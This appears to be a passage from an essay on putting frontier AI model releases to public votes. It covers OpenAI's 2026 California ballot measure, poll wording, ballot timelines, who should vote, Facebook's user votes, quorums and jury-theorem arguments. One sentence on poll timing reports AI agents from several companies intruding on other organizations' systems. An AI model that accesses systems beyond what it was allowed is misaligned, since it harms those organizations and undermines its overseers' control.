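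OpenAI put $10 million into the campaign committee and is the only contributor listed for the measure in *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot*, a page from the state's campaign finance regulator, the FPPC. Initiative campaigns in 2024 cost an average of $15.08 per required signature (Ballotpedia, 2025). At that rate, the measure's 546,651 required signatures would have cost about $8.2 million, so OpenAI alone could probably have paid for a place on the ballot. Several organizations supported the coalition behind the measure without knowing who was paying for it, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*.

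The state allowed signature gathering from February 10, and two days later Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead. OpenAI had paused the campaign but not withdrawn the measure, and in March more than two dozen organizations asked it to withdraw. One of their leaders, Adam Billen of the nonprofit Encode AI, argued that OpenAI was keeping the measure and the $10 million as a threat to legislators, according to the news site Decrypt (*Coalition Urges OpenAI to Scrap AI Ballot Measure Over Child Safety Concerns*).

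Both measures then failed for lack of signatures, Common Sense's original on July 7 and the merged one on August 21. None of the 14 November propositions in the California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2026) dealt with AI. The legislature acted instead, and on September 10 Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after a teenager who died by suicide after receiving advice from ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law sets time limits for minors and requires chatbot companies to alert parents to a threat of self-harm.

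Billen opposed the measure, and nobody has shown that the threat influenced the law. The idea is plausible, because Steyer said in January that quick legislation would save the sponsors the cost of a campaign. OpenAI, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon, also helped negotiate the law, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026). But the law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harm to users' mental health, so it is stricter than the initiative on the point critics complained about most. If OpenAI wanted to hold legislators to the terms of its own measure, it only partly succeeded.

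A public vote on frontier models would attract the same tactics, with more money at stake. An independent commission could write a neutral question, but it would also need the power to keep a company's decoy measure off the ballot, or at least to add a Swiss-style question about which measure voters prefer if both pass.

### Five polls on the speed of AI

The five national polls of 2026 that Hendrix compares show how much wording can matter even when nobody is trying to mislead.

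| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample and margin of error | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Jan. 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 points | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov | Sept. 16–18 | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development: stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% stop or slow down |
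| Quinnipiac | Sept. 24–27 | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | Should US companies stop or slow down "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% stop or slow down |
| AP-NORC | Sept. 24–28 | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
| Economist/YouGov | Oct. 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% too quickly |

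The CBS and Quinnipiac polls are the most useful pair because they asked adults what AI companies should do, about a week apart, and offered the same four courses of action. But Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and, unlike CBS, gave a reason to slow down, which was that somebody should evaluate the systems' safety first. Support for stopping or slowing down was 22 points higher in the Quinnipiac poll, and support for stopping outright was 30%, compared with 12% in the CBS poll. The polls' combined margin of error is about 4 points, so chance can't explain the gap.

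Wording is the most likely explanation, but the two pollsters may also have reached different people, because Quinnipiac usually interviews by telephone and YouGov uses an online panel. To isolate the effect of wording, one pollster would have to put each question to a random half of the same sample.

Timing matters too. Fox asked its question in January, before AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organizations' systems. In October, 71% of registered voters in the Economist poll thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 59% in Fox's. The incidents may explain part of the difference, as may Fox's narrower question, which was about the use of AI. AP-NORC and the Economist asked similar questions within two weeks of each other and got 64% and 71%, but AP-NORC sampled all adults and the Economist only registered voters. AP-NORC also mentioned the middle answer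 in its question, and 27% chose it, compared with 21% in the Economist poll.

Wording can't easily explain differences between the parties, because everyone in a poll answered the same question. Democrats were 10 points more likely than Republicans to give the cautious answer in the Fox poll, and 22 to 27 points more likely in the three fall polls with results by party. The wider gap is consistent with the midterm campaign, in which Democrats attacked the Trump administration for resisting regulation, but the comparison is between different pollsters. In the CBS poll, only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down.

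A majority took the cautious side on all five questions, so a yes-or-no vote on whether AI should develop more slowly would probably pass however the drafters worded it. If the law required 60%, the Fox and CBS results would fall short, and at two-thirds the AP-NORC result would too. A higher required majority therefore gives more power to whoever words the question.

The choice of answers matters as much. In the CBS poll, 12% wanted companies to stop, 43% to slow down, 37% to keep the current pace and 7% to speed up. If the ballot offered only a halt or the current pace, a halt would need votes from nearly nine in ten people who wanted a slowdown. It would probably lose, even though most respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop.

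A majority for slowing down AI also doesn't predict how people would vote on a particular product. When Klaus and colleagues asked Californians in 2025 about family members using AI for companionship, 46% were concerned and 43% were not. Courts can't enforce "slow down" as a rule, so drafters would have to say what companies must do and by when, and each detail might lose them some supporters.

### From filing to election day

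The OpenAI measure never reached a vote, but its legal timetable can be compared with what Anthropic did in the same months.

| Date | California measure | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dec. 5, 2025 | OpenAI files its initiative | |
| Jan. 8, 2026 | The sponsors file the merged text | |
| Feb. 10 | The state clears it for signature gathering | |
| Feb. 24 | | Staff begin wide internal use of Claude Mythos Preview |
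| April | April 17 is the recommended date for handing in signatures | Selected partners get Mythos Preview |
| June 9–12 | | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5, changes a safeguard, then switches both off |
| June 25 | Deadline for verifying signatures | |
| July 1 | | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |
| Nov. 3 | Election day | |

Election day is 333 days after the filing date, so a measure about the best models of early December 2025 would have come to a vote after Anthropic had introduced both Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Sponsors have 180 days to collect signatures, in this case until August 10, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative has Entered Circulation* (2026). But signatures handed in that late could not have counted for the November ballot. To meet the recommended date in April, the sponsors would have had to collect more than 8,000 valid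 signatures a day for 66 days.

Anyone who first heard of Fable 5 on June 9 and wanted Californians to vote on it had 16 days until the deadline. The state had taken 33 days just to clear the merged text. California normally votes on initiatives only at general elections in even-numbered years, so the next regular chance would be in November 2028, almost two and a half years after the launch.

Legislators can move faster. In August 2025 California's legislature called a special election on new congressional districts, and citizens voted about eleven weeks later. A state could vote on a model as quickly if it was willing to pay for a special election.

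Whether even eleven weeks is too slow depends on whether the company has to wait. If it does, the vote delays the release, much as government approval delays new drugs, though drug approval often takes far longer. The delay would do the most harm when the release includes an urgent security fix or when the company's foreign rivals don't have to wait. Meanwhile the company could keep using the model internally, and by the time voters approved it, a better one might be ready. If the company doesn't have to wait, citizens would be voting on whether to take away a product that many of them already use. They couldn't take away a model released with open weights.

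### Voting on standing thresholds

Voters could avoid this race by setting a standing threshold instead of voting on each model. For example, they might bar companies from releasing any model that can help an untrained person make a biological weapon unless outside evaluators confirm that its safeguards work. One vote would then cover every later model.

Another California initiative came close to this. It would have set up an independent commission to license AI companies and approve or reject increases in their systems' capabilities. The state cleared it for signature gathering on February 5, 2026, and its sponsor, Alexander Oldham, withdrew it three weeks later, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*.

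Voting on thresholds avoids the need for a new vote on every model, but it also means the public won't decide on releases. Somebody else has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic's exercise with the crop disease showed how uncertain that judgment can be. Leaving it to experts or officials may be sensible, but it weakens the argument from consent, because people would be agreeing to a rule without knowing which models it will let through.

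Thresholds also go out of date, so the rules for amending them matter. Requiring a two-thirds vote of the legislature makes it harder for companies to lobby legislators into weakening what voters passed, but also harder to strengthen the rules when a new danger appears. Drafters could let legislators tighten a threshold by simple majority and require a public vote to loosen it. Lawyers would argue about changes that do both, such as replacing an old test with a better one that more models pass.

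Or the threshold could expire after four years unless voters renewed it. By then they would have evidence about how it had worked. But companies could spend heavily to defeat the renewal, and if they succeeded, there would be no threshold.

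## Who would be entitled to vote, and how many would

Before anyone can vote on a model or a standing threshold, somebody has to decide who can vote. A vote can't settle this, because that vote would also need an electorate. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. People rarely notice it in national votes, since countries use the same electorate for nearly everything. It is harder to ignore with an AI model, which a company builds in one country and offers in almost every country.

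### Everyone whose interests a decision affects

The best-known answer is the all-affected principle, which gives a say in a decision to everyone whose interests it affects. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies this principle to AI systems that influence who gets a loan or a university place, and concludes that citizens must have a right to deliberate on the data such systems use and the goals they pursue. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticizes two essays about artificial general intelligence for presenting the people whose futures the technology would change most only as beneficiaries, with no part in deciding which risks are acceptable.

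The philosopher Robert Goodin worked out how far the principle reaches in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Countries usually let people who share a territory and a history vote together. This makes sense because neighbors' actions affect each other, but territory is only a rough guide to whose interests are connected. Limiting the vote to people whom a law binds would also leave out others it affects. A fishing quota, for example, binds only a country's own fishermen but also affects foreign ones. Similarly, a US ban on releasing a model would bind a few American companies and deprive a programmer in Nigeria of a tool.

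Whom a decision affects can depend on its outcome. Suppose a translator in Brazil would lose her job if a certain model were released. Approving the release would affect her, but rejecting it would leave her life unchanged, so nobody would know whether she belongs on the electoral roll until after the vote. Goodin considers the principle incoherent in this form. Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, defends it against him, and one could reply that a rejection affects the translator too, because it saves her job.

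Goodin prefers to include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. The translator would then qualify whatever the result. But the possible outcomes depend on what is on the ballot, and almost anything could be on it. Goodin concludes that the principle, taken seriously, means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since this can't happen, he falls back on international law, under which people could claim compensation for harm from foreign decisions. That might work for people who lost their jobs, but it wouldn't help those who died in an engineered epidemic.

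In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) adds that including people with no stake in a decision does no harm, because they would vote at random and not change the outcome. This holds only if people vote purely on their interests. Many people with little at stake in a particular model would vote on whether they like its maker or the country it comes from, so their votes would not be random.

Two other ideas would avoid a world electorate for every question. *Defining the demos* (Saunders, 2012) would limit what a majority may do to outsiders, much as the law forbids individuals to injure others. Americans could then accept a risky model for themselves but not impose a serious danger on everyone else. Since the worst dangers of AI would cross borders, somebody would have to judge before each release how serious they were. Goodin himself, in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction,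 Power, and Domination* (2024), proposes a higher tier of government whose voters would deal only with matters that cross borders. Frontier models would clearly belong to that tier, but it doesn't exist.

### Four possible electorates

The easiest electorate to organize is the citizens of the developer's country. For most frontier models that means Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity. Foreigners would have no vote, even those living in the United States, who include many of the people who build the models. But the authorities already have electoral rolls, so they can send each voter one ballot, and fake accounts wouldn't give anyone extra votes. A company couldn't hold such a vote alone. openPetition (2023), a German petition platform, notes in a design for online voting that only the state controls the register of citizens, and Anthropic found in June 2026 that it couldn't reliably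 tell which of its users were American. Voting online is also harder than logging in, because the system must check who the voter is, then separate the name from the ballot to keep it secret, and still let people without expert knowledge verify the count.

An AI company could reach its users much more quickly. Landemore points out that no government has ever had regular two-way contact with as many people as the largest AI companies have. But users have chosen the product, so they probably view it more favorably than other people do. A translator who had lost work to ChatGPT and refused to use it would have no vote. A new model also has no users before its release, so the company would have to ask the users of an older one.

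Users can open several accounts, and companies can run thousands of automated ones. Asking for a phone number or a payment card would stop most casual duplicates, but it would shut out people who have neither, and a determined group could buy phone numbers in bulk. The company would keep the electoral roll for a vote on its own product, so outsiders should audit the roll and the count.

An electorate of everyone online would include people who use no AI, but it would exclude the roughly one quarter of humanity that is still offline, and nobody keeps a register of the people who are online. Websites used to tell people from programs by setting small puzzles, but AI models can now solve them. The organizers could rely on government digital identities, but then each government would decide which of its people could vote. They could instead use biometrics, as the company World does when it scans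 people's irises so that each person can register only once. People could still sell or lend their credentials, though, and using World for a vote on OpenAI's models would make the vote depend on a company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded.

An electorate of all humanity would fit Goodin's principle best, but it would leave out children and people who aren't born yet. Goodin suggests guardians for future people, while Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that we can't affect people several generations from now, so the principle doesn't require us to include them. The practical difficulties are worse. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document. Many people live under governments that don't hold free elections and might fill in the ballots themselves. Someone would also have to enforce the result against a company whose country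 might have voted the other way.

Some existing electorates are based on what people have at stake. Bagnato, Müller-Török and colleagues describe a German vote for social security representatives that is open to pensioners and contributors, including foreigners and workers from the age of 16. This works because the system already has records of who pays. Nobody has a list of the people whom AI affects, so for now only a national electorate has a reliable roll for a binding vote on a model. The three wider electorates are better suited to advisory votes.

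### Facebook's user votes

The closest precedent from a technology company is Facebook's promise to be bound by its users' votes. After protests in 2009 over new terms of service, it gave users a vote on changes to its main policies. Under the later rules, a proposal went to a vote if it drew more than 7,000 comments. The result was binding if at least 30% of active registered users took part, and advisory otherwise.

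Facebook held three votes. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported the result of the first, Facebook announced the result of the second, and ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) gives the final tally of the third.

| Vote | Subject | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
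| April 2009 | New terms of service | About 640,000 | 0.32% | About 75% for the new terms | Waived the 30% rule and adopted them |
| June 2012 | Changes to terms and data policy | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for the old terms | Adopted the changes |
| December 2012 | Further changes, including an end to user votes | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% for the old terms | Adopted the changes |

Facebook waived the turnout threshold only when voters agreed with the company. After the first vote it said it would lower the threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, but the threshold was still 30% in 2012. By then the site had grown so much that a binding result needed about 300 million votes, up from 60 million. The last vote drew fewer than one vote for every 400 needed.

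eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* reported that Facebook cited this growth as a reason to drop the system. Facebook also complained that the rules rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality, according to *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). Both problems were real, but a lower threshold and a different trigger would have fixed them. Facebook instead replaced the votes with webcasts and a way to send questions to its chief privacy officer.

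Facebook said that it had tried hard to get people to vote in June 2012. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice your vote* disagreed, because only the roughly 2 million users who followed the site's governance page got a notice of the vote. If all of them had voted, turnout would have been about 0.2%. Low turnout is therefore weak evidence that users were indifferent, although many probably were, given how dry the changes were. The vote also shows the risk of letting the company that wants a change set the quorum and invite the voters. The release of a powerful AI model would surely interest more people than a data policy, but the same 30% quorum would require about 300 million of ChatGPT's billion monthly users to vote.

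### Low turnout and quorums

Facebook's last vote had hundreds of times as many participants as an ordinary opinion poll, but those participants selected themselves, whereas pollsters try to find a representative sample. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people mildly favor releasing a model and 400 strongly oppose it. If a tenth of the supporters and a fifth of the opponents vote, the release loses by 80 to 60, although most people favor it.

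*Assessment Voting in Large Electorates* (2017) describes what standard economic models predict when voting takes some effort. Supporters of the more popular side can rely on one another to vote, so a smaller share of them do, and each side is equally likely to win even when opinion is lopsided. The models also predict an upper limit on the number of voters, however large the electorate becomes. Real elections are less extreme because many people vote out of duty or habit, but Facebook's figures look a little like the predicted limit. About as many people voted in December 2012 as in 2009, though the number of users had grown fivefold.

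The paper's remedy is to vote in two rounds. A random sample votes first, and the organizers publish the result. Everyone else then chooses whether to vote, and the votes from both rounds count. In the model, the option that most people prefer almost always wins, and the total effort is about the same as in an ordinary vote. Making voting easier helps less, because reforms such as early voting and voting by mail raise turnout by only a few percentage points, according to Goodman and Stokes (2018) in *Reducing the Cost of Voting*.

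A quorum stops a small group from deciding for everyone, but it can also let opponents defeat a proposal by not voting. With an electorate of 1,000 and a quorum of 50%, a proposal to ban a model would pass if 350 people voted for it and 250 against. If the opponents stayed at home, turnout would be 35% and the ban would fail. Opponents of Italian referendums, which need a turnout of more than 50%, have often urged people to abstain for this reason. A developer would have reason to keep the campaign quiet in a vote on banning its model, as would the model's opponents in a vote on permitting its release.

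The drafters could instead require a minimum number of yes votes, say 30% of the electorate. The ban would then pass with its 350 votes whether or not the opponents took part, so they would gain nothing by staying away. This rule protects against tiny majorities almost as well as a quorum does.

### Letting turnout choose who decides

With an ordinary quorum, nothing changes if too few people vote. *Cloud Voting* (Gersbach and Kolleck, 2026) proposes that parliament decide instead. The procedure is for questions with two possible answers. The organizers invite a randomly chosen panel of citizens, who may vote or not, and the majority of those who vote makes a recommendation. Parliament makes its own. A constitutional rule, written before anyone knows the question, determines which recommendation becomes law at each level of turnout.

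The proposal rests on a mathematical model in which all citizens want the same outcome but don't know which policy will achieve it. The more an issue affects them, the more reason they have to study it, and people who have studied it are more likely to vote. High turnout is therefore a sign that the issue is important and that the panel's answer is reliable. Parliament knows how important the issue is and has some information about the right answer, but it may have a political bias.

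For every number of voters *n*, the best rule compares two expected losses to society, *C(n)* if the citizens decide and *P(n)* if parliament does, and gives the decision to whichever has the lower loss. This can't do worse than always letting the same side decide, because the constitution could also choose that rule. The result depends on how biased parliament is:

- With little or no bias, parliament is equally reliable at every level of turnout, while the citizens get better as turnout rises. Parliament should decide below a certain turnout and the citizens from there upward.
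- With a very strong bias, parliament ignores its own information. The citizens should decide however few of them vote.
- With a moderate bias, parliament follows its bias on small issues and its information on large ones. Higher turnout is then good news about both sides, and the best rule may switch between them more than once.

Gersbach and Kolleck think that parliament may handle a technical decision of limited consequence well even when few citizens are willing to study it. An example is whether a new classifier blocks too many harmless requests. Whether to allow superintelligence at all is a less technical and far more consequential question. But some AI questions are both technical and important. If hardly anyone understood why an obscure test for biological weapons mattered, turnout would be low and the rule would treat the issue as minor. A frightening campaign could instead bring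 out many people who had learned very little about the issue.

The comparison also assumes that the voting rule doesn't change how people behave. Citizens who expected parliament to agree with them could stay at home to leave the decision to parliament, just as they can with a quorum. The model further assumes that everyone wants the same outcome, which leaves out conflicts between winners and losers, a large part of AI politics. It is still useful for judging Facebook's rule, which let the company decide unless turnout was very high. A high threshold is a mistake if whoever decides at low turnout is strongly biased, as a company is about its own product.

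### When the majority has less at stake

Suppose that 1,000 people can vote on a model that would save 600 of them $100 each, cost 100 translators $10,000 each, and make no difference to the other 300, who don't vote. Release wins by 600 to 100, although it would cost the translators $1 million in total and save the majority only $60,000. Majorities can also deny people benefits. If 600 voters are slightly uneasy about a model that could help to find a drug for 50 patients, they can outvote the patients.

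Goodin's 2024 chapter defends equal votes with an argument that works for ordinary elections. Representatives decide many matters, so a voter with little at stake in one usually has more at stake in another, and the differences roughly even out over time. He admits that this may fail for a body with a single purpose, such as a school board, and it may fail for a vote on one AI model for the same reason.

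Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss giving more votes to people whom a decision affects more. In the example, each translator would get 100 votes and the release would lose by 10,000 to 600. But somebody would have to measure how much each person is affected. Goodin points out that people would exaggerate if the organizers asked them. Also, nobody knows for certain before a release which jobs will disappear. In another scheme, from Goodin and Tanasoca, all citizens get the same total voting power and divide it among decisions as they like. Over a series of votes on AI, translators could save their voting power for the one on translation. If there were only one vote, everyone would use all their voting power on it, and the result would be the same as with one vote each.

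*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that neither simple surveys nor weighted voting can justify curtailing a minority's fundamental rights. Courts can keep such rights off the ballot, but hardly any country treats keeping one's occupation as a fundamental right, so this wouldn't help the translators. Requiring a majority of 60% or two-thirds would protect people only against change, making it harder to release a model that hurts the translators but also one that helps the patients.

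A remedy other than extra votes may work better. Mark Warren, writing in the same volume as Goodin, argues that people should have more influence over a decision the more it affects their ability to shape their own lives, but that votes are only one kind of influence. Others include legal standing and representation by advocacy groups. Translators could have one vote like everybody else, plus a legal claim to compensation if the release went ahead.

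How fair it is to give each voter one vote depends on the danger. A catastrophe that killed everyone would harm all voters equally, so one vote each seems fair. If a model mainly threatens certain jobs, the ballot text should say what the people who lose them will get.

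## What voters can know, and whether many votes add up to a good answer

A vote that is fair to everyone who takes part can still produce a bad decision. Economists and philosophers have long argued that voters have little reason to study what they vote on, and that those who are wrong may all be wrong in the same direction. Defenders of democracy reply that a large group can be right much more often than its individual members. But this holds only under certain conditions, and a vote on an AI model meets some of them poorly.

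### Why studying may not pay

In *Economic Theory of Political Action* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs made the classic argument that voters have little reason to inform themselves. Gathering information makes sense only if the expected benefit outweighs what the voter gives up, which is mostly time. The benefit is the gain from getting the right result instead of the wrong one, multiplied by the chance that her own vote decides it. In a large electorate that chance is so small that even a little study isn't worth the time. Downs therefore considers political ignorance "a highly rational response to the facts of political life", and economists now call it rational ignorance.

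Suppose ten million people vote on whether to permit a model, and support is equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55%. The chance that one vote decides the result is then about one in a million. If the right result is worth $1,000 to a voter, studying the question is worth at most a tenth of a cent to her, even if it is certain to change her vote from wrong to right.

The calculation changes if the voter cares about other people. If the state has 20 million residents and the right result is worth $1,000 to each of them, it is worth $20 billion in total, and a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the vote is worth $20,000. That would justify a lot of reading, so the argument gives only selfish voters a reason not to study. Downs himself lists other exceptions, such as people who enjoy being informed, expect a very close result or want to influence how others vote.

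The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman raised another objection in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2013). The tiny chance of casting the deciding vote can explain people's ignorance only if they know how tiny it is. Voters who don't know this must be uninformed for some other reason. This strengthens the case for a vote on AI, because a voter who is merely uninformed might read the official leaflet, while one who has calculated that study is pointless will throw it away.

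People also pick up some information without seeking it out, for example through conversations and the news. Many now learn about AI this way, by using it at work. They learn how well a chatbot drafts a letter, but very little about whether it could help somebody design a virus.

### Errors in the same direction

A vote can pick the right answer even if most voters don't know it. Suppose a million people vote between two options, 10,000 of them know which is right, and the other 990,000 guess. The guesses split almost evenly, so the right option gets about 505,000 votes and wins. Scholars call this the miracle of aggregation.

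The economist Bryan Caplan accepts the arithmetic but denies that uninformed voters guess at random. If they lean the wrong way by 51 to 49, the right option in the example gets about 495,000 votes and loses. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, he argues that they do lean the wrong way on economic policy. His main evidence is a survey in which 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists with doctorates answered the same questions about the economy. The public was more skeptical than the economists of markets and of trade with foreigners, more inclined to measure prosperity by jobs instead of production, and more pessimistic about the future.

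Caplan tested whether the economists were biased by estimating what people with average incomes, job security and political views would think if they had a doctorate in economics. The economists' higher incomes and greater job security explained less than 20% of the gap between their views and the public's. Taking ideology into account made the gap slightly larger, because the economists were mostly moderate Democrats, not the conservatives their critics imagined. More educated members of the public also tended to answer more like economists. Neither self-interest nor ideology therefore explains most of the disagreement, but as Caplan admits, this doesn't prove the economists right.

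One of these errors, measuring prosperity by jobs, could matter in a vote on AI. People who make it will tend to oppose a labor-saving model even if it makes the country richer. But economists' confidence that displaced workers find other work is based on experience with earlier machines, which could do only some kinds of work. If AI learns to do nearly all kinds, the public may turn out to be right to worry about jobs.

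Beliefs about dangerous technology are a closer comparison. In a 2006 Cato Unbound essay with the same title as the book, Caplan mentions convincing evidence that the public holds biased beliefs about toxicology and cancer. Toxicologists agree on a good deal, so researchers can measure the public's errors against their view. It is plausible that voters also share errors about the risk of an AI catastrophe, but AI experts disagree so widely about that risk that it is hard to say in which direction voters are wrong.

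### A right to competent decisions

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that ignorant voters wrong other people even when the result is good. He starts from a jury that pays no attention during a trial and then convicts the defendant. She has a complaint whether or not she is guilty, because the jury gambled with her life. From this he draws the competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to deprive people of life, liberty or property, or to alter their prospects significantly, by forcing an incompetent decision on them. The principle applies to each decision separately, so a jury's good work in other cases doesn't excuse one careless verdict.

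Voters also impose momentous decisions on people who can't refuse them. Brennan therefore thinks countries should let people vote only if they can show they are competent. He admits this would be unjust too, because reasonable people could object to whatever test a country used, but he considers it less unjust than letting everyone vote.

If voters banned Fable 5 without knowing what it does, a programmer who relies on it would have a complaint of this kind. So would the victim of an attack if voters carelessly approved a dangerous model. The principle doesn't justify leaving the decision to AI companies. It doesn't strictly apply to them, because a company that launches a model doesn't force anyone to obey it. But one of Brennan's reasons for the principle is that nobody should expose others to undue risk, and that applies to careless executives as much as to careless voters.

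The comparison with juries has a practical weakness, because a court can question a few dozen people and dismiss the unsuitable ones, but no one could do this fairly with millions of voters. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* argues instead that voters need to know less if political parties offer only sound options. An independent commission could do the same for a ballot on AI by checking that both answers are defensible. But the commission would then make the most important safety judgment before anyone voted.

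### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument that large groups decide well comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version. It has these conditions:

- Voters choose between two options by majority, and one option is correct whatever the voters think.
- Each voter chooses the correct option with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half.
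- The votes are independent, so learning that one voter was right doesn't change the chance that another was.

Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right the more people vote, and the probability approaches 100%. For an odd number of voters *n*, it is

P = Σ (n choose k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single voter.

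In a large group, each voter needs to be only slightly better than chance for the majority to usually be right. If 1,001 people are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time. But if each is right 49% of the time, the majority is right only about 26% of the time, and adding more such voters lowers that figure further.

The jury theorem assumes that one option is correct, so it doesn't apply to the part of a decision about AI that involves choosing how much danger a country should accept. Even if a majority vote is a fair way to make that choice, the theorem gives no reason to think the answer is correct.

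The competence condition is also harder to meet than it looks. Suppose 95 of 100 new models are safe and five are dangerous, and voters approve all of them because earlier launches went well. Each voter is right 95% of the time, yet the majority approves every dangerous model. For the majority to catch these, voters must be right more than half the time about the dangerous models as well as the safe ones. Approving a dangerous model is the more serious mistake because the harm may be impossible to undo, whereas voters can later approve a safe model they wrongly rejected.

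### When voters share a mistake

Independence is the most doubtful condition. A secret ballot keeps people from copying each other's votes, but they still read the same news and trust the same authorities. If a widely read story is false, it misleads many of them at once.

Suppose voters are normally right 55% of the time. With probability 0.3, a false message, such as a forged test report, reaches all of them, and they are right only 45% of the time. In a large electorate, the majority is almost always right without the message and almost always wrong with it, so it is right about 70% of the time. The average voter is right 52% of the time (0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 45%). The table compares this electorate with independent voters, including some who are also right 52% of the time on average.

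| Number of voters | Independent, each right 49% of the time | Independent, 51% | Independent, 52% | Shared message, 52% on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 51% | 52% | 52% |
| 101 | 42% | 58% | 66% | 64% |
| 1,001 | 26% | 74% | 90% | 70% |
| 10,001 | 2% | 98% | Over 99.9% | 70% |

In the electorate that shares a message, the majority is already as reliable as it can get with 1,001 voters, and adding ten million more would not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general theorem of this kind. As a group grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. So if the chance of the false message fell from 30% to 10%, the majority would be right 90% of the time. Honest information can therefore improve a large electorate's decisions more than higher turnout can. The next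 section covers experiments on how easily campaigns mislead voters in practice.

Voters who lack time to study can follow someone they trust. Downs points out that people use party ideologies this way, to avoid comparing policies one by one. In a vote on a model, they could follow an independent evaluator such as METR. If everyone did, and the evaluator was right 80% of the time, the electorate would be right 80% of the time too. This is better than 70%, but the voters would add no knowledge of their own, and the government could get the same answer by asking the evaluator.

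Discussion before the vote can help or hurt. Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, model a group choosing between two options. There are nine pieces of evidence, five for the better option and four for the worse, and each of three people starts with three pieces. Two people have two pieces for the better option and one for the worse, so the majority is right. The third has two for the worse option and, seeing that the others disagree, shares them. The others now have three pieces for the worse option and two for the better, so they change their minds. All three now agree on the worse option, so nobody has a reason to share the rest of the evidence.

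Large groups do better in the model. They may go through the same reversal, but the remaining supporters of the better option are likely to win the others back by sharing their evidence, because almost every piece of evidence in a large group is held by someone who eventually makes it public. The result also depends on how the evidence is spread at the start. Real people don't always share what they know or change their minds when they should, so the model shows how public debate could correct an error, but not that it usually will.

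### Diversity instead of ability

Hélène Landemore makes a different argument for large groups. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), she claims that a group's intelligence depends less on how able its members are than on how differently they think. Including more people is a simple way to increase these differences. She relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, often summed up as "diversity trumps ability".

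A simplified version of an example from a critic, Álvaro Romaniega, shows the idea. A problem has four solutions, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Anna can improve a 25-point solution to 50 and a 75-point solution to 100, but she can't improve a 50-point one. Ben is less able and can only improve a 50-point solution to 75. Starting from 25, Anna alone would stop at 50, as would a hundred people who think exactly like her, but Anna and Ben together would reach 100.

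Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that the theorem assumes nearly everything it is supposed to prove. It assumes that the diverse group contains everyone needed to reach the best solution. The group of top performers consists of copies of a single person who sometimes gets stuck, whereas real experts differ from each other. The theorem also requires that all members agree on which solutions are better and that no member ever makes a solution worse. Under assumptions that Romaniega considers more realistic, the more able group does better. *Democracy isn't that smart* (2017) also questions whether Hong and Page's results support a case for democracy.

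These objections don't rule out the modest point that a different way of thinking can help a group that is stuck. But even if the full theorem held, it would have little bearing on a public vote, because Anna and Ben improve on each other's work, while voters only mark a ballot. Landemore makes this distinction herself, writing that when a group only adds up its members' judgments, diversity matters no more than ability does, but just as much. Her stronger claim therefore fits citizens' assemblies, where people can learn from one another, better than referendums.

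A formula also associated with Page applies to averaging numerical estimates. The squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose a model will eliminate 10,000 jobs, and two people guess 6,000 and 12,000. In thousands, their squared errors are 16 and 4, or 10 on average, and the variance of their guesses is 9. The group's squared error is therefore 10 minus 9, or 1, which matches the fact that its average guess of 9,000 is off by 1,000.

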